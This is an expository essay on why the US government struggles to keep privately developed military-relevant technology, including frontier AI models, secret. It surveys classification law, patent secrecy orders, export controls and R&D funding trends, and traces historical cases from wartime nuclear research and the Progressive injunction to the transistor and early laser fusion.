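# Why governments struggle to control security-sensitive technology that private firms develop

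## What governments can make secret, and who now pays for research

Governments keep some technology secret, including nuclear weapon designs, code-breaking methods and spy satellites, because a rival who learned how it worked could copy it or find a defence against it. For much of the twentieth century, the state usually owned the technology it wanted to keep secret. It paid for the research, bought the results and required the scientists to follow government security rules. Private firms now develop some technology of comparable military value with their own money, for customers around the world. The most prominent recent example is the frontier model, an AI model among the most capable at a given time.

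If a government laboratory built software that could find unknown flaws in a power grid's computers and break in through them, officials would almost certainly keep its workings secret. A company that trains an AI model with the same ability can describe it in public, sell access to it and largely decide for itself how closely to guard it. Such a model is classified-grade technology, which means that a government that controlled it would keep its details or use secret, or restrict them, on security grounds, whether or not anyone has formally classified it. It is usually also dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, so secrecy would take a useful product off the market.

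Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Buchanan had worked for four years in a secure room where he could not bring a phone. He said that staff at AI companies do not share their models at San Francisco house parties, but do discuss the techniques behind them, which he thought had tremendous value. A national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024 offered the companies help with security. It did not make their research secret, and the ordinary rules of classification would not have allowed it to.

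### The ownership rule

When a government classifies information, it formally declares the information secret, and people who disclose it without authority face penalties. The Congressional Research Service, in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, says classification is meant to reduce the chance that people or foreign nations will obtain government-held information without authorization and use it to harm the United States. An official marks a document as confidential, secret or top secret, and a person may then read it only with a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for the information in their work.

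President Obama set out the US rules for classifying information in Executive Order 13526 of 2009. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify, and the information must fall into one of the categories that the order lists. The official must also judge that disclosure could damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. Finally, the order covers only information that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government.

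Frontier AI would easily fit the list of categories, which includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, but it does not meet the ownership condition. A company that pays its own researchers to train a model on computers it owns or rents has produced the model for itself. Regulating a company, even closely, does not put its information "under the control of" the government, because the order ties control to the agency that originated the information and has authority to regulate access to it.

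Because the rule covers information "produced by or for" the government, it could apply to much private work during the Cold War. Aircraft makers and electronics firms were as private then as AI companies are now, but when they worked on defence contracts, they produced information for the government, which officials could classify. The state's legal power over the work therefore depended largely on who paid for it. Under the same wording, an agency that tests a company's AI model can classify its own findings, since it produced them, but the company remains free to describe the model and sell it.

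A president can remove the ownership condition by signing a new executive order, but that would not impose secrecy on firms that haven't agreed to it. The order directs the executive branch and, through contracts and clearances, binds people who have accepted its terms. Imposing secrecy on other firms would require a statute and invite a constitutional challenge, because US courts presume that prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unconstitutional.

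### Four tools that apply to private work

Congress and the executive branch have other ways to restrict technology that the government neither owns nor paid for. Each covers one kind of thing: a particular subject, a patent application, a transfer to a foreigner or a contract.

| Tool | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Information on nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use in energy production, whoever produced it | Every other subject |
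| Secrecy order | An invention in a US patent application, with or without public funding | Work whose owner never applies for a patent |
| Export licence | Controlled goods, software and technical information going to foreign countries or foreign nationals | Transfers between Americans inside the country; published information; fundamental research |
| Purchasing conditions | Whatever a supplier accepts in a government contract | Firms that turn the contract down; work outside its terms |

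Restricted Data is the broadest of these within its subject, because under the "born secret" doctrine such information is classified from the moment it exists, even if nobody has applied for a patent, signed a contract or sent anything abroad. Congress has created no equivalent category for AI.

The conditions a government can attach to a purchase depend on its bargaining power. If it is the main customer, it can ask a supplier to clear its staff, lock up its drawings and refuse other buyers. If it is one customer among many, it has less power to do so, and it may come to need the product more than the supplier needs the sale. Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, described the department's reliance on the AI of one company, Anthropic, as a shocking realization that led to the break between the two (Ma, 2026). This is one official's account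 of a dispute in which he took part, but it shows a senior buyer worrying about dependence on a supplier. During the Cold War, a contractor would more often have worried about dependence on the Pentagon.

### How a patent application becomes secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which grew out of wartime practice, is the clearest case outside the nuclear field of a government power to keep private work secret. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Invention Secrecy Act*, the US Patent Office rescinded 6,575 wartime secrecy orders after 1945, but the number in force had risen again to nearly 2,400 by 1951, when Congress made the system permanent.

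When an inventor applies for a US patent, Patent Office staff screen the application and let defence agencies inspect it if the subject might bear on national security. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a law firm's guide, lists weaponry, cybersecurity and encryption among the sensitive fields. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office issues a secrecy order. Examiners may still review the application and find that the invention deserves a patent, but the office will not grant one while the order stands. The inventor must keep the invention secret during that time, and risks a fine, up to two years in prison and loss of the right to a patent for revealing it. Inventors can claim compensation under the Act. Outside war and national emergency, orders last for a year at a time, and agencies can renew them indefinitely.

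The law applies even to people who never took public money. Ordinary classification cannot cover inventions that the government neither owns nor controls, but this law can, as the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that collects the statistics, has pointed out.

The numbers show that agencies seldom use it that way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces Patent Office figures showing 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The available figures for fiscal 2025 are second-hand. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent practice, gives 6,543 orders in force. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that now includes figures from after its date, gives the same total, with 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn. Applying those changes to the official 2024 total gives exactly 6,543, which is some reason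 to trust the count.

Most of these orders cover work in which the government already had a stake, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted when the total stood at 5,680. Officials call an order on a private inventor with no government support or property interest a "John Doe" order. Agencies imposed 21 of them in fiscal 2020, 29 in 2021, one in 2022, 25 in 2023 and none in 2024, and the video gives 18 for 2025. The six-year total is 94, or about 12 percent of the 776 new orders of every kind. In 2024, new orders of every kind nearly tripled, from 125 to 356, with the Navy and the Air Force behind most of them, but none was a John Doe order.

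The small number of orders may also have kept the power from being challenged in court. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders were especially open to challenge as prior restraint, but it knew of no inventor who had brought such a case. The legality of secrecy orders on purely private work was therefore largely untested at that point, and a government that used them against a large company with good lawyers would be taking a risk.

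A more basic limit for frontier AI is that a secrecy order requires a patent application, which nobody has to file. An AI company can instead keep its training methods and model weights as trade secrets, leaving the Patent Office with no application to screen. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

### Why a conversation can count as an export

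An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations. The separate International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and military technical data.

The definition of an export in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers shipments abroad and also the release of controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *What is a deemed export?*, explains that the regulations treat such a release as an export to the person's country or countries of nationality. Showing a foreign engineer a drawing or explaining a manufacturing step aloud can therefore count as an export,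 even if nothing leaves the building.

The reasoning is that people take technical knowledge with them when they move. Suppose a US chip maker needs a licence to send a production method to a certain country. If it could freely teach the method to a citizen of that country who worked in its California plant, the engineer could go home and use it, and the licence requirement would accomplish very little. The regulations therefore apply when the foreign national receives the knowledge. They do not apply in this way to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Running a program in that form reveals much less about how it was built than reading its human-readable source code would.

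The deemed export rule does not cover citizens, lawful permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule also exempts research that uses publicly available information, as well as fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* says that most university research therefore involves no deemed exports. The university adds that arms rules use different terms but similarly regulate releases of military technical data to foreign persons.

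A company with an international research staff can thus run into export control in its own offices. This makes export control more intrusive than its name suggests, and helps explain why US officials used it in the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models. But it does little to stop Americans from sharing controlled information with each other, and published information generally falls outside the licensing rules. Classification prohibits both unauthorized sharing and publication, because it limits access to people with a clearance and a need to know, whatever their nationality.

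### Who pays for research

Whether a government can make research secret depends heavily on whether the work was "produced for" it, so who funds research matters legally as well as economically. US federal funding for research and development peaked as a share of gross domestic product in 1964, at 1.86 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the federal office that compiles the figures. That was roughly 67 percent of all US research and development, based on a national research total of $19.1 billion and an economy of about $685 billion. Business paid for about 31 percent.

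Business funding for R&D overtook federal funding in the 1980s, according to the National Science Foundation's *New report shows that business R&D funding dominates the U.S. R&D enterprise*. The latest official estimates, in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, put the national total for 2024 at $792 billion in 2017 dollars. Business funded $592 billion of that (about 75 percent), the federal government funded $148 billion (about 19 percent), and universities, charities and state and local governments funded the rest. The 2024 figures rest partly on what firms expected to spend and are likely to be revised, but no plausible revision would close the gap.

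After inflation, federal research funding in 2024 was nearly twice what it had been in 1964, but business spending grew much faster. Federal money also shifted away from private firms. In 1964 firms carried out about 57 percent of federally funded research, work that officials could classify because the firms did it for the government. By 2024 the firms' share was about 19 percent, and government laboratories and universities did most of the rest. In constant dollars, federal funding for research inside companies peaked at $54 billion in 1987 and was $28 billion in 2024. This shift may matter more for classification than the overall funding shares, since it means that fewer of the country's industrial researchers work on terms that bring their results under the ownership rule.

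The imbalance is wider in AI. Civilian federal agencies budgeted about $1.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2023, a figure that excludes the Defense Department. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported spending about $45 billion on research and development across all its products in 2023. Alphabet does not report its AI spending separately, but if only a tenth of that money went to AI, it spent more than twice what all the civilian agencies budgeted.

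### Buchanan's claim

Buchanan told Klein in March 2025 that AI was "basically" the first revolutionary technology "that is not funded by the Department of Defense". He listed nuclear weapons, space, the early internet, the early microprocessor, large-scale aviation, radar and GPS as earlier technologies that came from defence money. He granted that private companies had done much of the inventing, but argued that the government's central role had helped it understand each technology and shape its direction. With AI, he said, the government has neither that understanding nor that influence by default.

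Buchanan made a slightly different version of the argument in late 2025, in an interview with Schneider, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said AI was probably the first technology since the railroad to come almost entirely from the private sector. For the technologies in between, he said, private firms might have done the work, "but the government's cutting the check".

Buchanan's later wording, "government", is easier to defend than "Department of Defense", because civilian agencies paid for much of the American nuclear and space programmes. Early computing supports his claim well. In 1943 the US Army backed ENIAC, a room-sized machine with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, because it needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them. Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) describes the project as a gamble no private company would have taken. The microprocessor is a weaker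 example. Intel designed its first one for a Japanese calculator company, although military and space buyers had earlier done much to sustain the market for integrated circuits. AI also received public funding. Buchanan told Schneider that people in the defence and intelligence agencies would point to the AI research they had funded in the 1980s. His claim holds best for current large models, because companies have paid for the training themselves.

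Funding totals cannot show whether public money also brought control. The histories of nuclear weapons, laser fusion, encryption and satellite imagery can test this. If paying for a technology is what let the state guard it, secrecy should have held for publicly funded work and failed for privately funded work. A private invention that officials managed to keep secret would count against the claim, as would a state-funded one that leaked or that another country worked out for itself.

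## Nuclear weapons research, where the state owned the work

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which treats nuclear secrecy as a precedent for AI, quotes Enrico Fermi, whose team built the first nuclear reactor. In a remark that *Physics Today* printed in 1955, after his death, Fermi said that physicists had started the secrecy, rather than generals or security officers, and that Leo Szilard was mostly responsible.

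### The physicists' own censorship

Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany to escape the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to make the patent secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on participants' papers and interviews. Leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable and suspected that he wanted money. According to a note in his *Reminiscences*, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent, and five weeks later he sent a telegram to reinstate it. In the meantime he had learned that scientists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus with neutrons. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb.

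Szilard was now working at Columbia University in New York, as was Fermi. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that fission did release neutrons. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a pact to laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would register the date of each discovery but delay publication, and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results.

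The pact could not work without Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which refused to join. The team's members believed in open science and doubted that everyone else would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They also feared that a rival who published first would win the money they needed to develop nuclear power. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true number is about 2.5). Within weeks, German scientists had written to their education ministry and war office about uranium, and a British physicist had decided to warn his government.

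Szilard tried again after war began in Europe, asking a US government committee on uranium to organize secrecy. The only reply came from an admiral who attended in April 1940 and said the physicists could censor themselves. Szilard had already done so with his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, which the editor acknowledged on the 14th (Tate, 1940), and had asked the journal not to print it. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium.

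In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was deciding what American journals could publish on the subject, without government involvement.

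The censorship was a clue for foreign scientists. That month, two Soviet physicists reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the United States had a large secret project.

### Did the carbon secret matter?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and the figure was low enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to serve as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to.

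According to Weart, this may have changed the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, an error the American figure might have corrected. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also works as a moderator, and never obtained enough of it. *New report* (2015), from the AI safety research group MIRI, likewise concluded that Szilard's efforts as a whole had probably slowed the German project.

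Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and reached a different conclusion. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite from the manufacturer Siemens. They calculated its absorption from the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, L is the distance the neutrons travelled, and σₛ is carbon's tendency to scatter neutrons. German and American physicists both used a value for scattering that was about a fifth too low, so both overestimated absorption. Bothe and Jensen arrived at 9.2 millibarns, the millibarn being a unit for the likelihood of a nuclear reaction. When Park and colleagues reworked the result with modern data, they got about 7.7.

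On the same corrected basis, the worst graphite that Fermi considered scored 5.5, and the graphite made specially for his reactor scored 4.1. The German material was worse, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe missed the boron, but Wilhelm Hanle, at the University of Göttingen, found it a few months later, and the German Army knew about the problem when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The Army rejected graphite because it thought nobody could make a purer kind in practice. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, and its steelmakers needed what there was. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania.

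German physicists would thus have learned little from the withheld number. Werner Heisenberg, one of the project's leading physicists, had already predicted almost exactly the value that Fermi and Anderson later measured, and Hanle had given the main reason Bothe's was higher. If the Americans had published their value in 1940, the Germans might still have searched harder for pure graphite, so the secrecy may have helped a little. But there isn't much evidence that it kept Germany from building a reactor.

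### How the state took over the work

Federal money came slowly at first. H. D. Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that the Army and Navy transferred $6,000 for materials in February 1940. The military's early judgement of people was also poor. In an August 1940 report quoted in The New York Review of Books, US military intelligence called Fermi a Fascist and Szilard "very pro-German", and advised against employing either man on secret work. Officials did not follow this advice, which would have excluded two of the physicists who understood reactors best.

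The graphite supply changed greatly once the government became a determined buyer. Szilard had repeatedly pressed National Carbon, the largest American graphite firm, for purer material, but the company replied that removing the boron would take more research than it wanted to do. In 1942 Norman Hilberry, a physicist on the government project, told the company's president that he could get the order the highest priority in war production. The War Production Board took over the firm's capacity within a week, Park and colleagues write. Company scientists ran the furnaces hotter and longer, and even had workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The last shipment arrived on 2 December 1942, the day Fermi's reactor achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

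By then the Army was running the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Quist writes in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that all of the project's atomic-energy information was secret from the start, and that officials thought little about the principles behind this until they had to decide what to release. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists consulted 12 of the corporations that had worked on the project. It accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in the longer run, perhaps twenty years later.

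### Restricted Data

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and wrote the wartime practice into law. The Act gave the Commission ownership of fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. It also created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power. Data stayed in the category unless the Commission determined that publishing them would not harm the common defence and security.

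Congress replaced the law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or
- the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

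This definition applies no matter who produced the data or paid for them, which is the basis of the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the doctrine would apply even to an undergraduate who worked out a weapon design alone. A person who passes on such data commits a crime only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it. The Act also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

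The 1954 Act was mainly meant to bring private companies into nuclear power. A company could now build and own a reactor under a federal licence, and the Commission could give the company's cleared employees access to the Restricted Data they needed for the work. Congress also relaxed the test for declassification, so that the Commission could release data that posed no "undue risk" to defence and security. But the government still owned the nuclear fuel, and reactor owners leased it until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The Commission later applied the Restricted Data rules to privately funded research as well, notably on laser fusion.

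### Why control was feasible

An American company that wanted to develop nuclear weapons on its own terms in 1950 would have had only one lawful customer, the US government. Since it would also have needed a great deal of money, it would probably have asked the government to pay for the research. A government contract would then have made the results government information under ordinary classification rules.

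The company would next have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which the Atomic Energy Commission owned by law. To learn what earlier researchers had found, its engineers would have needed clearances, which the Commission could refuse or withdraw. Bombs had no consumer market, so the company could not have sold them elsewhere if it had rejected these terms.

Large companies did much of this work under contract, and secrecy lost them few sales because bomb components had no commercial customers. Nuclear power created a civilian market after 1954, but households bought electricity and never handled the technology that produced it. The government could therefore deal with a fairly small number of licensed companies at known sites.

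Officials could also count and guard plutonium, unlike an idea. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his design, Zhang and Henderson write, but he had no plutonium to build it with. Phillips said he wanted to show the need for stronger safeguards on the material.

### What got out anyway

The government itself released much information about the bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb was possible, perhaps the most valuable fact for a rival deciding whether to fund its own. On 11 August the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the wartime project that President Truman had approved. Quist explains that Smyth and Tolman had drawn up rules for its contents. Among other things, they considered whether competent scientists already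 knew a fact or could deduce it, and whether a team of 15, with no more than five senior members, could discover it within a year in a good college laboratory. The report left out how to build the bomb, but foreign governments could learn from it which methods of producing the bomb material had worked. Soviet publishers soon issued a Russian translation.

Spies supplied much of what the report omitted. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed a few months later. Rules meant to keep outsiders from the information did not stop him, because he had passed security checks and worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme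 a year or two.

Foreign scientists also made the same discoveries independently. Between June 1939 and February 1940, according to Weart, researchers in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union concluded, without publishing, that a reactor would work if they could find a suitable moderator. In January 1941 Fermi and Bothe performed the same test on graphite ash within two weeks of each other, and neither could explain the result. Four senior scientists who reviewed documents for the Manhattan Project told Groves in August 1946 that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". Britain tested a bomb in 1952, although the 1946 Act had cut it off from American information. But British scientists had worked on the wartime project, so this was only partly an independent discovery.

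State ownership therefore did not keep the science secret for long, even when the state had paid for all of it. Control over materials and plants was more effective. It kept nuclear weapons out of private hands and forced other governments to build expensive industries of their own, even after they knew how to make the weapons.

### United States v. The Progressive

The born secret doctrine had its main test in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, toured weapons plants with the department's permission, and read encyclopaedia articles and other public material. He pieced the design together from these sources, none of which gave him all of it. When the magazine sent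 a draft to the department to check its accuracy, officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

Government lawyers acknowledged that much of the information was already public. They argued, as Zhang and Henderson recount, that the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, a writer could create a secret by combining public facts.

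In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication of Morland's article until the court could hear the full case. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that those papers were historical and that no statute had authorized a ban on them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but that wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war, which no later ruling could repair.

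Warren also made the Act's intent requirement easy to satisfy. According to Zhang and Henderson, once he found that the information could injure the United States, he largely assumed that the publisher had reason to believe it would. This reading would leave little protection for a writer who published in good faith.

The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, other people tried to show that they could find the same information. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter describing much of the same design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied hydrogen bombs as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day because the injunction no longer protected a secret, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. Neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. The main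 judicial support for applying the doctrine to independent work is therefore a temporary order from a single trial judge, which does not bind other courts.

### The transistor

Nuclear weapons were an extreme case. Private companies did much of the country's other military research during the Cold War, and some inventions of great military value came from work the government had not commissioned. One was the transistor, a small electronic switch and amplifier that physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, first demonstrated in December 1947. It could replace the bulky vacuum tubes in radios, telephone equipment and computers.

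Bell Labs had already encountered government secrecy. Soon after the discovery of fission, two of its physicists, William Shockley and James Fisk, calculated how much uranium a reactor would need, and AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, applied for a patent. Walter Brattain, one of the transistor's inventors, recalled in an interview with Weiner (*Walter Brattain*, 1974) that the application went into the secrecy file during the war. When officials opened the file afterwards, he said, the Bell application had the earliest date, but the company withdrew it and left the credit to the people who had built reactors.

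Brattain said the military had not paid for the transistor work, although History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor* notes that wartime government spending had greatly expanded semiconductor research at Bell Labs and elsewhere. Bell Labs felt obliged to tell the armed services about a device with obvious military uses, but it didn't want them to classify it. On 23 June 1948 its research director, Ralph Bown, demonstrated the transistor to a group of officers and told them that the press would see it the following week. He deliberately did not ask whether it should be secret because, Brattain explained, officers who had to answer that question would have been afraid to say no. The announcement would go ahead unless the officers raised the matter themselves.

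According to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), some officers wanted to keep the device secret, at least until they better understood what it could do, but none formally objected. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory believed they had made the same thing and wanted to share the announcement. Shockley and Bown hurried to Washington and persuaded them that they had not. Bell Labs then held its press conference on 30 June, according to PBS's *The Big Announcement*.

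The episode shows how much depends on who has to act. The transistor became public because officials did nothing, which would have kept it secret had it been Restricted Data. It does not show whether the military could have kept the transistor secret. Officials might have tried a secrecy order on Bell's patent application, and Brattain thought the company would have resisted any attempt at classification. Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. Shockley told the Los Angeles Times, in *It's Been 40 Years Since the Age of Transistors Was Quietly Launched*, that without him someone would have invented the transistor within five years.

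AT&T also had commercial reasons to spread transistor technology. It licensed other manufacturers and taught them how to make transistors, and the federal antitrust suit it faced from 1949 would have made it risky to keep the invention to itself. Yet the same group of companies could keep secrets when its contracts required it. From 1949 a subsidiary of Western Electric, which was part of the group, ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, for the Atomic Energy Commission.

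The armed services got much of what they wanted from the transistor by buying it. Western Electric and a few other firms had made about 90,000 of the earliest type by 1952 and sold most of them to the military. From 1955 to 1960, the federal government bought 36 to 48 percent of all American semiconductor devices by value, according to figures reproduced in History of Computer Communications. The rest, more than half, went to other buyers, whom strict secrecy would have shut out.

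The military also benefited from having many suppliers. In *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951*, McMahon (1990) recalled a five-day meeting at Bell Labs in September 1951 for companies that might make or use transistors. McMahon thought a nationwide industry served the military as well as AT&T. Officials did impose some secrecy on the manufacturing methods by classifying the proceedings of the next symposium, held in April 1952, but they later allowed their release as a two-volume manual. Engineers in the industry called it "Mother Bell's Cookbook", according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*.

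## Laser fusion and laser enrichment, two private inventions made secret

For more than a decade after 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission rarely had to apply the Restricted Data rules to work it had no part in. Companies that wanted nuclear information got it through a contract or an access permit, and accepted the Commission's security rules in return. That arrangement came under strain when companies began developing sensitive technology themselves, first with gas centrifuges and then with lasers.

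### The centrifuge companies

Officials had foreseen the problem. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations printed a study of the born secret doctrine by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian. Hewlett found that in July 1947 the attorney general told the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress had probably meant the law to cover private work. The attorney general admitted that laymen might doubt this and suggested that Congress add a few words to make it clear. The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, but nothing more happened.

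In 1960 several American companies wanted to start work on gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235, the isotope that can fuel a bomb, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. The Atomic Energy Commission was reluctant to refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and the United States wanted to win the world market in nuclear technology. But a centrifuge plant might be cheap, small and easy to hide, which would help any country that wanted to build a bomb in secret.

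The Commission first offered to show the companies the government's centrifuge data if they followed its security rules, shared all the technical data they produced and licensed their inventions to the government for a royalty. Its staff noticed that a company that did not want the government's data could avoid all these terms. The Commission therefore issued a rule, which took effect in April 1961, applying the terms to everyone working on centrifuges, "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired".

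By 1963 the staff doubted this was enough. A few companies had contracts abroad for nuclear devices that the rule did not list, and others were developing equipment for ordinary industry that could also help make bomb material. The Commission could have declassified the industrial uses, but many of the engineers had worked on its secret projects, and the staff feared that others would take what they knew to private firms. In July 1964 they drafted a rule saying that Restricted Data could come from someone who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". Anyone who wanted to share such data would need a permit.

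The staff also considered forbidding private people to pass on or receive centrifuge data. They rejected the idea because it would have raised too sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without due process and compensation. The Commission showed its draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, before asking for public comment. The Forum objected that companies would have to reveal trade secrets to get a permit, and that in their experience the Commission had not always kept such secrets from competitors.

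Meanwhile, the Commission's own contractors had moved far ahead of the private companies. The staff proposed to stop giving companies the government's centrifuge data but let them continue their own work under the stricter rule. The Commission was therefore regulating private work on a technology while funding a rival programme. The same conflict of interest arose, more bitterly, over laser fusion.

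### Brueckner's calculation

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A hydrogen bomb uses X-rays from a fission bomb to compress its fusion fuel until the nuclei join. After the laser was invented in 1960, physicists wondered whether intense light could similarly compress a tiny pellet of fusion fuel and produce bursts of energy small enough for a power station.

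Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1968 the Commission sent him to a conference in Novosibirsk, in the Soviet Union, on new approaches to fusion. French, Italian and Soviet researchers were using lasers to heat fusion fuel. When he returned, he got government money to study the idea. He remembered it as a Commission grant, but according to Scienceline (2015) the Commission was not interested and the Defense Department paid.

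Brueckner told the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), that he and a computing expert then simulated a laser striking a small sphere of deuterium and tritium. They expected the light simply to heat the sphere. Instead, in the simulation, the sphere's surface evaporated, and the resulting pressure drove the rest of the fuel inward. The compressed fuel then gave off large numbers of neutrons, the particles released when these nuclei fuse.

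Brueckner was also consulting for KMS Industries, a company run by Keeve Siegel, a former physics professor with a reputation for taking risks. Siegel wanted to develop the idea. Brueckner took his results to the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. But in 1969 Commission security officials told him the work was classified and he had to stop.

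The Atomic Energy Commission had rewritten its laser policy that summer in *Lasers and Laser Applications* (1969), a bulletin dated 20 June that set out rules it had agreed with the Defense Department. Under these rules, heating a uniform piece of matter with a focused beam was unclassified, but using the inertia of surrounding matter to compress a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, was secret. Brueckner had set out to study heating but had found a method that used compression. His fuel was not special nuclear material, so the Commission was presumably worried about how closely his method resembled a hydrogen bomb.

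### The terms for KMS Fusion

Brueckner and Siegel appealed to the commissioners. The Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually allowed the work to go ahead, and Siegel set up KMS Fusion in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Brueckner thought the dispute had delayed them by only a few months. He told Wellerstein that the Commission had been strict but fair, although Wellerstein notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

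Permission came with conditions. Brueckner's papers suggest that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen, and that nobody who had worked on earlier military laser projects could join. Brueckner did not remember either. The second condition would have helped show that the company was not using the government's ideas, which soon became the main dispute.

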